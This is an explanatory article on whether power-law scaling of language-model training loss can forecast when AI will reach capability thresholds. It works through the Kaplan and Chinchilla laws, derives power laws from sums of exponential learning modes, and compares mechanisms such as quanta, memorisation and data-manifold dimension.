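# Can power-law training loss be extrapolated to forecast AI capability thresholds?

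## Training loss, power laws and the forecasting question

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. During training the loss falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and the slow part often follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training data, model size or computing power ("compute") shrinks the remaining error by about the same factor. Developers extend such curves to decide how large a model to train. Some forecasters extend them further to predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

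In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers should compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It is harder to say whether loss can also forecast what a model will be able to do, and in which year.

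### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss depends only on the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model assigns "chocolate" a probability of, say, 0.25 after "I really like", its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss would be about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 at a probability of 0.01.

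The average of these numbers over a long text is the *cross-entropy* per token, which is what "loss" means below. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. *Log-perplexity* is another name for this average, and *perplexity* is its exponential. A loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "the coin came up", a perfect predictor would still split its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails", and would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, either way. As Liu explains in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities. The first is the entropy of the true distribution of next tokens, which is a property of the text and is called the *irreducible loss*. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which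 measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is called the *reducible loss*. Both depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this is an obvious obstacle to comparing different companies' scores.

### The power laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu (2017) reported what was then the largest study of how error falls with data. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of their datasets. Error fell as a power law in all four domains, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better architectures reduced error but did not change the exponent. The power law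 applied only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data the models did no better than guessing, and with enough data their error would level off at an irreducible minimum.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was a bottleneck. Their law for size is L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. It has no term for irreducible loss, so doubling the parameters multiplies the entire loss by 0.95. They noted that the trend must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

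Most later studies add a constant because it fits better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes. The best-known version comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69,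 A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried, and the formula is now named after it. Other researchers have disputed the fitted values, as *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) mentions in passing, but the form is still in use. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five parameters.

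The term E matters a great deal for extrapolation. A pure power law y = B/D^β satisfies log y = log B − β log D, so it is a straight line with slope −β on logarithmic axes. Adding a constant to y bends the line. The reducible loss, L − E, therefore lies on a straight line, while L flattens out towards E. The table shows this with the fitted values, for a model so large that A/N^α is negligible.

| Training tokens | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall in total loss from the row above |
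|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.240 | 2.930 | |
| 10 billion | 0.651 | 2.341 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 0.342 | 2.032 | 13% |
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 1.869 | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 1.784 | 5% |

The reducible loss in each row is 52 percent of that in the row before, but the total falls by less each time. Extending a straight line through the first two totals on logarithmic axes gives 1.19 nats at 10 trillion tokens, far below the floor of 1.69. The straight line implicitly assumes that E is zero, and Liu blames this assumption for biased exponents in early work. Subtracting E can also introduce error, because researchers cannot observe E directly. They estimate it in the same fit as the exponents, so an error in one distorts the others.

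### Three curves with one name

"Loss scaling" can refer to any of three curves. One is the *within-run curve*, which plots loss against training steps in a single run. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted this curve and found that, after an initial phase, the part of the loss due to unfinished training falls as a power law of the number of steps, with an exponent of about 0.76.

An *across-run curve* plots the final losses of many runs that share one training recipe against model size, data or compute. The Chinchilla formula describes such curves. A plot against compute alone takes less compute to produce because it requires only the best loss at each budget, whereas a fit in both model size (N) and token count (D) requires good runs over a whole grid of the two, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* explains.

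A point halfway along a within-run curve looks like a point on an across-run curve, and confusing the two contributed to expensive training decisions. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule that ends when the run ends. Early in a run scheduled for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached on the same number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped lead Kaplan's team to favour size over data. Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the bias to the use of early portions of unfinished runs. Hoffmann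 and colleagues recommended scaling size and data equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. By then the industry had built models such as Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens.

A *frontier series* plots the loss of successive leading models against their release dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse a frontier series of 13 OpenAI *base models* (models after pretraining and before any later training). Its slope steepened sharply in early 2026. Compute, data and algorithms can all change from one point to the next. If better architectures move the whole curve down, as Hestness and colleagues found, then a frontier series moves from one across-run curve to another, and its slope is not an exponent in the Chinchilla sense. Raschka wished for the same plot with training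 compute instead of release date on the horizontal axis.

### From a curve to a date

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of performance on a task, and a forecast tries to predict when a model will reach it. An early example involves MMLU, a test of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects, on which random guessing earns 25 percent. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best model would score 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. A paper dated March 2022 reported that Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent. The Chinchilla formula has no term for exam scores, so it could not have predicted this result.

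A forecaster who uses a loss curve to predict when AI will reach a capability threshold has to reason about the modes behind the curve, the loss of future models, the performance that corresponds to that loss, and when those models will arrive. Any of these four steps can fail even if the others hold.

A model's error may consist of many *learning modes*, components that shrink independently, in the simplest case exponentially, each at its own *rate*. The *mode spectrum* lists these rates and the amount of loss in each mode. Someone who knew the spectrum would have a reason to expect the power law to continue, and would know its *cutoff*, the point where the slowest learnable modes run out and the power law ends. Kaplan and colleagues thought that loss curves from within a training run should contain information about one such spectrum, that of the Hessian, a matrix describing the curvature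 of the loss around the current parameters. They also admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Liu accepts that modes explain the power law in linear models trained on squared error, but argues that in language models it comes from cross-entropy and the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, regardless of the data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear.

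Loss can be extrapolated without knowing any of this. Liu cites GPT-4, whose performance OpenAI predicted from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large runs from small ones, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

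Even a perfect loss forecast covers only average next-token prediction, while capability thresholds concern performance on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in ability. The relation between loss and task performance also changes over time. *Post-training*, the later training that shapes how a base model solves tasks, raises performance without changing the base model's loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied downloadable reasoning models using the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. At a fixed base-model perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. A base-model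 loss that is too high to reach a threshold one year may therefore be low enough a year or two later.

Neither within-run nor across-run curves include dates, so a forecaster must also predict when somebody will train a model of the required size on the required data. Small errors in the earlier steps of the forecast become large errors in this one. Suppose that models pass some exam once their loss reaches 1.80 nats. With the fitted values above, a very large model reaches that loss after 5.7 trillion tokens. If the true threshold is 1.78 nats, the model needs 11.7 trillion tokens, about twice as many. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their losses varied by about 0.02 nats, the same as the difference between these thresholds, across runs that differed only in their random seed.

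## How many exponential modes add up to a power law

A sum of exponential decays can follow a power law if their rates differ enough. The standard derivation uses gradient descent on a quadratic loss, which is much simpler than training a language model but has an exact solution.

### One exponential for each eigenvector

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, with best value w*, and its reducible loss is ½λ(w − w*)². The constant λ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of w*. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope of the loss, λ(w − w*), times the learning rate η from w. This multiplies the error w − w* by 1 − ηλ. Since the loss is proportional to the square of the error, after t steps it is (1 − ηλ)^(2t) times its initial value, which is approximately e^(−2ηλt) when ηλ is small.

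How fast the loss falls depends heavily on curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the error shrinks by 10 percent per step, and less than a billionth of the loss remains after 100 steps. If the curvature is 0.01 instead, the error shrinks by 0.1 percent per step, and 82 percent of the loss remains after 100 steps.

In a model with many parameters, the slope for one parameter usually depends on the errors in the others. The Hessian, the curvature matrix, records these interactions. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that do not interact with one another. The error along eigenvector k, whose eigenvalue is λ_k, shrinks exactly like the error of a one-parameter model with curvature λ_k. The reducible loss is therefore a sum of exponentials:

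L(t) = c₁e^(−r₁t) + c₂e^(−r₂t) + c₃e^(−r₃t) + …

Each term is a learning mode. Mode k contributes c_k to the initial loss and decays at the rate r_k = 2ηλ_k.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, derive this sum for linear models, whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Here λ_k measures how much the features vary along direction k from one example to the next, so the model first learns the patterns that vary most. The formula also approximates very wide neural networks, because their parameters can move so little during training that the network stays close to a linear function of them. This is called lazy training.

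### From the spectrum to the exponent

If every mode had the same rate, the sum would be a plain exponential. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this happens when the features vary equally in all directions, whatever the model is trying to learn. To get a power law, they assume that rates and losses both fall as powers of the mode's rank. Number the modes from fastest to slowest, and let mode k have the rate k^(−b) and an initial loss of k^(−a), in units where the fastest mode has a rate of 1. The exponent a must exceed 1, or the total loss would be infinite. Then

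L(t) = Σ k^(−a) e^(−t/k^b)

The exponential factor is almost 0 when k^b is much smaller than t and almost 1 when k^b is much larger. At time t, then, the model has learned roughly the first k* = t^(1/b) modes and has hardly started on the rest. The remaining loss is the sum of k^(−a) over all modes beyond k*. An integral approximates this sum as k*^(−(a−1))/(a−1), and putting in k* = t^(1/b) gives

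L(t) ≈ t^(−(a−1)/b) / (a−1)

The exponent of the power law is (a−1)/b. Each tenfold increase in training multiplies the number of learned modes by 10^(1/b), which divides the remaining loss by 10^((a−1)/b). The curve is steeper when a is larger, because more of the loss is in the fast modes, and flatter when b is larger, because each further mode is slower to learn.

The exponent does not depend on this argument's simplifying assumption that every mode is either learned or untouched. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtain the same exponent by approximating the sum with an integral and finding the mode that contributes most at time t. The integral has an exact solution, (1/b) Γ((a−1)/b) t^(−(a−1)/b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives the constant multiplying the power of t for a = b.

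Bordelon and Pehlevan also tested the formula on real networks. They computed the spectra of infinitely wide networks of several depths on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, fitted a and b, and accurately predicted the test-loss exponents of trained networks 500 units wide. Deeper networks learned faster because their eigenvalues fell off more slowly (a smaller b). On small colour photographs, a convolutional network had a better exponent than a fully connected one because its slow modes carried less of the loss.

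### An example with 10,000 modes

Let a and b both equal 1.5. The exponent is then 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, so halving the loss takes eight times as much training.

At t = 1,000 the model has learned about 1,000^(2/3) = 100 modes. The boundary between learned and unlearned modes is gradual, but narrow compared with the whole range of modes. Mode 10 retains less than a trillionth of its original loss, mode 100 retains 37 percent, and mode 1,000 retains 97 percent. Modes beyond the hundredth account for about 90 percent of the remaining loss. With infinitely many modes, the total remaining loss is 0.179, compared with 0.2 from the rough argument above.

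Now suppose there are only 10,000 modes. The slowest has a rate of 10,000^(−1.5), or one millionth, so the model learns it at around t = 1,000,000. Beyond this cutoff no slower modes remain, and the loss falls exponentially. Every further million steps divides the loss by at least 2.7, whereas under the power law each successive million would divide it by a smaller factor than the one before.

A different limit arises if the slower modes exist but the model is too small to learn them. Their loss then stays at its initial value. The table compares both cases with an unlimited spectrum.

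| Training time t | Modes with rates above 1/t | Loss, unlimited modes | Loss, 10,000 modes in all | Loss, unlimited modes but only 10,000 learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 2,154 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0017 | 0.022 |
| 10,000,000 | 46,416 (unlimited case) | 0.008 | 0.00000003 | 0.020 |

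With 10,000 modes, the loss is already 11 percent below the power law at t = 1,000 and about half the power-law value at t = 100,000. The missing modes would have added an almost constant 0.02, which would make up a larger share of the total as the other modes' contributions shrink. The exponent measured between neighbouring rows rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and then to 1.05, so the curve bends downwards on logarithmic axes well before the cutoff.

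The last column includes the 0.02 contributed by the unlearnable modes. The loss stays within about 1 percent of the unlimited power law up to t = 100,000 and then flattens. Someone who saw only this run could mistake the floor of 0.02 for irreducible loss, although a larger model could remove part of it. Subtracting the floor gives the column for 10,000 modes in all, with its early bend and exponential end.

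### Limited models and limited data

The same reasoning produces power laws in model size and data. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies a linear model with N adjustable weights, each attached to a random mixture of the underlying features. The model trains for a time t on a fixed set of P examples. N weights can represent at most N independent directions, and P examples contain information about at most P. Training time, model size and data can therefore each limit the number of modes k* that the model learns, and in every case the remaining loss is about k*^(−(a−1)).

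When model size N is the limit, k* grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−(a−1)). When the number of examples P is the limit, the loss falls as P^(−(a−1)). When training time t is the limit, the exponent is smaller, (a−1)/b, because k* grows only as t^(1/b). In the example with a = b = 1.5, halving the loss takes eight times the training time but only four times as many weights or examples. Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the different exponents in simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. For very easy tasks, with a greater than 2b + 1, the exponent for size and data is 2b instead, but they consider such tasks rare in natural data.

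These results correspond only loosely to the Chinchilla formula. Its term for model size, A/N^α, would be the loss in modes that the model is too small to learn. Its term for data, B/D^β, is harder to match. In the simplest form of language-model training, the model sees each token once, so more data also means more training steps. Bordelon and colleagues find no separate data limit in that case, so β should be the exponent for time. The fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 would then imply a = 1.34 and b ≈ 1.2. These values of a and b are only illustrative, since language models do not minimise a squared error.

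The two exponents also determine how best to divide compute between model size and training time, if compute is proportional to their product. For a = b = 1.5, training time should grow as the 0.6 power of compute and model size as the 0.4 power, and the loss then falls as compute to the power −0.2. With ten times the compute, the best choice is about 4 times the steps and 2.5 times the parameters. As b approaches 1, both powers approach 0.5, which matches the recommendation that Hoffmann and colleagues reached by experiment.

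Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, had earlier derived the power laws for size and data in a model with an explicit cutoff. They generate each example from M hidden features, whose variances fall as a power of their rank. The learner sees N random mixtures of these features and fits the best linear prediction to D examples. Because it always finds the optimum, the model contains no training time. Rates and losses have the same exponent here, a = b, and with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights) the loss is approximately proportional to

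(1/N + 1/D)^(a−1) − (1/M)^(a−1)

as long as N and D are both below M. If D is much larger than N, adding examples barely helps and the loss levels off at a value set by N. The same holds with the roles reversed. Both effects resemble what Kaplan and colleagues observed in language models.

The term with M is the cutoff, and it also takes effect early. For a = 1.5 and ample data, Maloney and colleagues' solution implies that a model with M/4 features has only about 56 percent of the loss that a pure power law would give. If the model is large and the training labels have no noise, the loss drops to zero when the number of examples reaches M, because the learner then has enough equations to solve for every hidden feature. With noisy labels, the loss falls in proportion to 1/D once both the model and the dataset exceed M.

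In 2022 they concluded that language models had not yet shown any effect of a finite M, and proposed measuring M for natural language by fitting the formula to larger models. In their model, a power law without deviation is evidence that M is much larger than both the model and the dataset, but it does not show how much larger.

They also explain how a network can have more usable modes than the raw data contains. A small photograph has only a few thousand pixel values, so the raw spectrum of such images can contain only a few thousand modes, far fewer than a large network has parameters. Passing the images through random nonlinear units lengthened the power law in the spectrum, but a purely linear map did not. The number of usable modes can therefore grow with the network until the number of examples limits it. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyses mathematically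 how such spectra pass through random projections and nonlinear layers. If each layer preserves the exponent, the power law in the data can still govern learning deep inside a network.

### Smooth spectra and sparse spectra

Late in training the fast modes have decayed, so the shape of the curve depends only on how much of the loss decays at each slow rate. The derivation therefore does not require a list of modes with rates k^(−b).

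A continuous spectrum shows this most cleanly. Suppose that the initial loss is spread over rates r according to a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(α−1) e^(−r/θ). The scale θ sets the typical rate, and the shape α, which is unrelated to the α in the Chinchilla formula, sets how much of the loss lies near a rate of zero. The loss at time t is the average of e^(−rt) over this distribution. Multiplying the density by e^(−rt) only changes the 1/θ in its exponent to 1/θ + t, so the integral keeps its form and gives exactly

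L(t) = L(0) (1 + θt)^(−α)

When θt is large, this is a power law with exponent α. It is flatter near t = 0. On logarithmic axes, the slope reaches half its final value at θt = 1 and 91 percent at θt = 10. Novikov derives the same formula for gradient descent, with 2ηθ in place of θ because the distribution there describes eigenvalues instead of rates.

When the modes of the spectrum with rates k^(−b) are dense, the loss per unit of rate is proportional to r^((a−1)/b − 1). A gamma distribution with α = (a−1)/b has the same form near r = 0. The two spectra differ at high rates, so their loss curves differ early in training but converge to the same exponent.

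Sparse spectra approximate a power law almost as well. If modes have rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and each carries 46 percent as much loss as the one before, their sum stays within about 2 percent of a power law with exponent 1/3 for as long as the series continues. Seven such modes, plus a constant for all slower modes, cover roughly the same range of training times as the 10,000 modes in the example above.

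For modes to add up to a power law, their rates therefore have to cover the whole range of timescales over which the power law holds, and the loss has to fall by a steady factor from each timescale to the next. No particular number of modes is required, which limits what anyone can infer about the modes from the curve.

### The power law of practice

Psychologists encountered the same ambiguity before machine-learning researchers did. People respond faster as they practise a task, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Early studies fitted a power law to average response times, and this became known as the power law of practice. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that individuals improve exponentially and that averaging their response times can produce a power law even if no individual follows one.

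Suppose two people start with equal room for improvement, and one closes the gap at a rate of 1 per session and the other at 0.1. Their average gap shrinks at a rate of 0.55 at first, but at only about 0.1 once the fast learner has almost finished, even though neither person's rate has changed. With many people whose rates follow a gamma distribution, the average gap follows the curve (1 + θt)^(−α) exactly. Novikov cites studies that found gamma-distributed learning rates in large samples of people acquiring cognitive skills and in factory records of assembly times.

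*Refining the Law of Practice* (*Psychological Review*, 2018) describes the power law as an artifact of averaging. It compared several laws, accounting for differences in their flexibility, and found that a clear majority of the experimental tasks supported an exponential that starts after a delay.

The parallel with neural networks is only partial. Psychologists wanted to know how one person learns, and averaging over people hid that. A neural network's loss is the sum of its modes, so a power law in that sum is a property of the network itself. In both cases, though, a smooth power law can arise from components that do not follow one.

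### What the derivation assumes

Besides a squared error, the derivation assumes that the modes stay fixed, that they do not influence one another, and that the step size is constant. Real training violates all three conditions to some degree.

A linear model's modes stay fixed because its features stay fixed. A neural network outside the lazy regime changes its features as it learns, and this can change the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues tested the size of this effect in networks trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in images. From the spectrum at the start of training, they estimated b = 2.0 and a − 1 = 0.15, which predicts that loss falls as a power law in compute with exponent 0.15/3, or 0.05. Linearised versions of the networks followed this prediction closely. The real networks learned new features throughout training and improved substantially faster with compute.

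*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) finds that learning new features leaves the exponents unchanged if the initial features of a very wide network can already express the target well, in a precise mathematical sense. On harder tasks, feature learning can improve the exponents. A spectrum measured at the start of training may therefore predict the wrong exponent for these harder tasks.

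The modes are exactly independent when each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. In practice, each step uses a random batch of m examples, which introduces noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the error in each mode adds noise to all the others, in proportion to η²/m. When the steps are small enough or the batches large enough, this coupling is negligible and the exponent (a−1)/b applies. If the steps are too large for the batch size, the loss grows.

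If the step size changes during training and there is no noise, each mode decays exponentially in the sum of the step sizes so far, so this sum replaces time in the power law. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the sum grows only as √t, and the exponent in the example halves from 1/3 to 1/6, even though the spectrum hasn't changed.

Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, add noise that does not fade as the model improves. With this noise, a large constant step size learns the slow modes sooner but leaves a persistent error, while a small one reduces that error but slows every mode down. If the best constant step size is chosen for each run length, the final loss falls as a power law in run length with exponent (a−1)/(a−1+b). For a = b = 1.5, this is 1/4 instead of 1/3. If the step size can also vary within a run, the best possible exponent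 is (a−1)/max(a, b), which is again 1/3 in this example.

The learning-rate schedule cannot always make up for the noise. With a = 3.5 and b = 2, the noise-free formula gives an exponent of 1.25, but the best constant step size achieves only 0.56 and the best schedule 0.71. Even the best schedule falls short of the noise-free exponent whenever a is greater than b, and small GPT-2-type language models behaved as the theory predicts for this case. A forecaster who knew the whole mode spectrum would therefore still need the noise level, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule to predict the loss curve.

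## Other mechanisms that produce the same curve

Exponential modes with a = b = 1.5 add up to a loss that falls as training time to the power −1/3. Discrete skills that a model learns one after another can produce the same curve, and so can the softmax function in the output layer, almost regardless of the data. Other explanations of the power law start from the geometry of the data or from the way networks fit many features into few dimensions. These explanations lead to different predictions about what a model will learn next and when it will stop improving.

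### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. The model learns the most useful quanta first, and the share of tokens that the k-th quantum helps to predict follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

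Suppose each token depends on at most one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that depend on it. A model with the first n quanta then has reducible loss only on tokens that depend on a later one. The share of such tokens is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the reducible loss also scales roughly as n^(−α).

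If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N and the loss falls as N^(−α). If the model needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, it learns the n-th quantum once D × n^(−(α+1)) reaches that number, where D is the dataset size. Then n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

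Exponential modes with a = b = α + 1 have exactly these exponents. For α = 0.5, both explanations give 1/3 for training time and 1/2 for model size, so they cannot be distinguished by the slopes of their loss curves. Only the individual components behave differently. When the loss from the 100th exponential mode has fallen to 37 percent of its initial value, the loss from the 200th has fallen to 70 percent, whereas the loss from the 200th quantum has not fallen at all by the same stage of training.

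To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a task, multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is on, and it determines which three of the remaining 100 bits matter. The answer is whether an odd or even number of those three are on. Each of the first 500 bits therefore corresponds to a separate skill, and the skills' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned the common skills first. The loss on each skill plateaued and then dropped sharply. Because the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly. It fell roughly as predicted, though the results were noisier for model size than for data.

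Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explain the plateaus. Their model receives each skill as a ready-made function and only has to adjust its strength, which is the product of two trainable numbers. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other. At the start of training both are small, so they hardly grow. The larger they become, the faster they grow, until the skill nears full strength and little error remains to correct. The strength R_k of skill k therefore follows an S-shaped curve,

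R_k(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2ηp_kSt))

where S is full strength, p_k is the skill's frequency and η is the learning rate. A skill that starts at a millionth of full strength spends about two-thirds of its way to 95 percent below 5 percent. An exponential mode has no such waiting period. Its loss falls fastest at the very beginning.

All skills follow the same curve, but on timescales inversely proportional to their frequencies p_k, so the timing of one skill determines the timing of the others. Nam and colleagues calibrated a single constant on the most frequent of five skills and could then predict when a real two-layer network would acquire the other four as they increased training time, data or model size. Their frequencies were proportional to k^(−1.6), so the fifth skill takes 13 times as long as the first. A skill that appears suddenly can therefore be predictable, but only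 to someone who knows the list of skills and their frequencies, both of which the experimenters chose in this case.

Nobody has such a list for a language model, although Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta in one by clustering its gradients. They also measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size, as expected if the prediction depends on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell gradually over several sizes. The gradual declines fit the theory, because a token may depend on many quanta, but they fit exponential modes equally well. Unlike the parity rules, the tokens also did not separate into solved and unsolved groups. Losses near zero were the most common, but tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats contributed most of the average loss.

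The theory also predicts the data exponent from the size exponent. A size exponent of 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, implies a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. However, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites a later fit to the same runs with a data exponent of 0.37, for which the theory would require a size exponent of 0.59. Fits to the same data differ too much to test this prediction precisely.

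If the theory is right, a model always learns the most frequently useful quantum that it still lacks. The loss curve does not identify this quantum, and the drop in loss is too small to show when the model learns it. The n-th quantum removes a fraction α/n of the reducible loss, which is 0.005 percent for α = 0.5 and n = 10,000. If the list of quanta is finite, the curve bends below the power law as the model nears the end of the list, and improvement stops with the last quantum. A model too small to learn the whole list stops improving earlier, at a higher loss.

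### Rare cases and fine distinctions

Power-law frequencies produce the same exponent even without anything that deserves the name of skill. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that only memorises. It stores the correct label of every item it sees and makes an error only when an item is new. An item with probability θ is still unseen after n examples with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the expected error is

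E(n) = θ₁(1 − θ₁)^n + θ₂(1 − θ₂)^n + θ₃(1 − θ₃)^n + …

For small θ, each term is close to θe^(−θn), so the error is another sum of exponentials. If the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)), the same rate as for quanta. In any single run, the learner acquires each item in one step, but the average over many random datasets is exponential for each item. Abrupt and exponential learning are therefore easy to confuse in averaged data.

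Hutter also varied the distribution. With m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Power laws are therefore common in this model, but most have an exponent of 1, much steeper than in language modelling. Hutter notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically have exponents of 1/2 or 1, and conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity. If so, a shallow loss curve would help forecasters, because it would mean there is always more to learn.

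Chance determines which item the memorising learner acquires next, but after n examples most of the remaining error comes from items with a probability near 1/n. If the number of items is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially. However, the learner cannot generalise from one item to another, which is the main thing a language model has to do.

Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, start from generalisation and do not assume that frequencies follow a power law. They assume that realistic inputs vary in only d independent ways, even if each input contains many more numbers. Such inputs lie on a manifold, a d-dimensional surface inside a larger space. A network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions of width s, so N is proportional to s^(−d), and halving s requires 2^d times as many parameters.

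In the simplest version, the network gives one constant answer per region. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the error is at most proportional to s, and the squared error to s², which is N^(−2/d). Many networks can instead fit a sloping plane in each region, which reduces the error to about s² and the squared error to s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 1/3 in model size would then mean d is 12.

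Sharma and Kaplan measured d independently, from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in a trained network's last hidden layer. The relation held in small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary d. They also tested image classifiers and GPT-type language models. For the language models, d was so large and uncertain that they could give only a lower bound, which is weak support for a specific exponent. They compared this bound with the d of about 53 implied by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, which comes from a fit without irreducible loss. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 would again imply a d of about 12.

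On this account, a larger model draws finer distinctions everywhere at once rather than learning things one after another, and the power law continues as long as the data contain finer variation to capture. Sharma and Kaplan ask what determines the model size at which scaling breaks down. Knowing the exponent is not enough to answer this, because the exponent depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, not on how fine the variation is.

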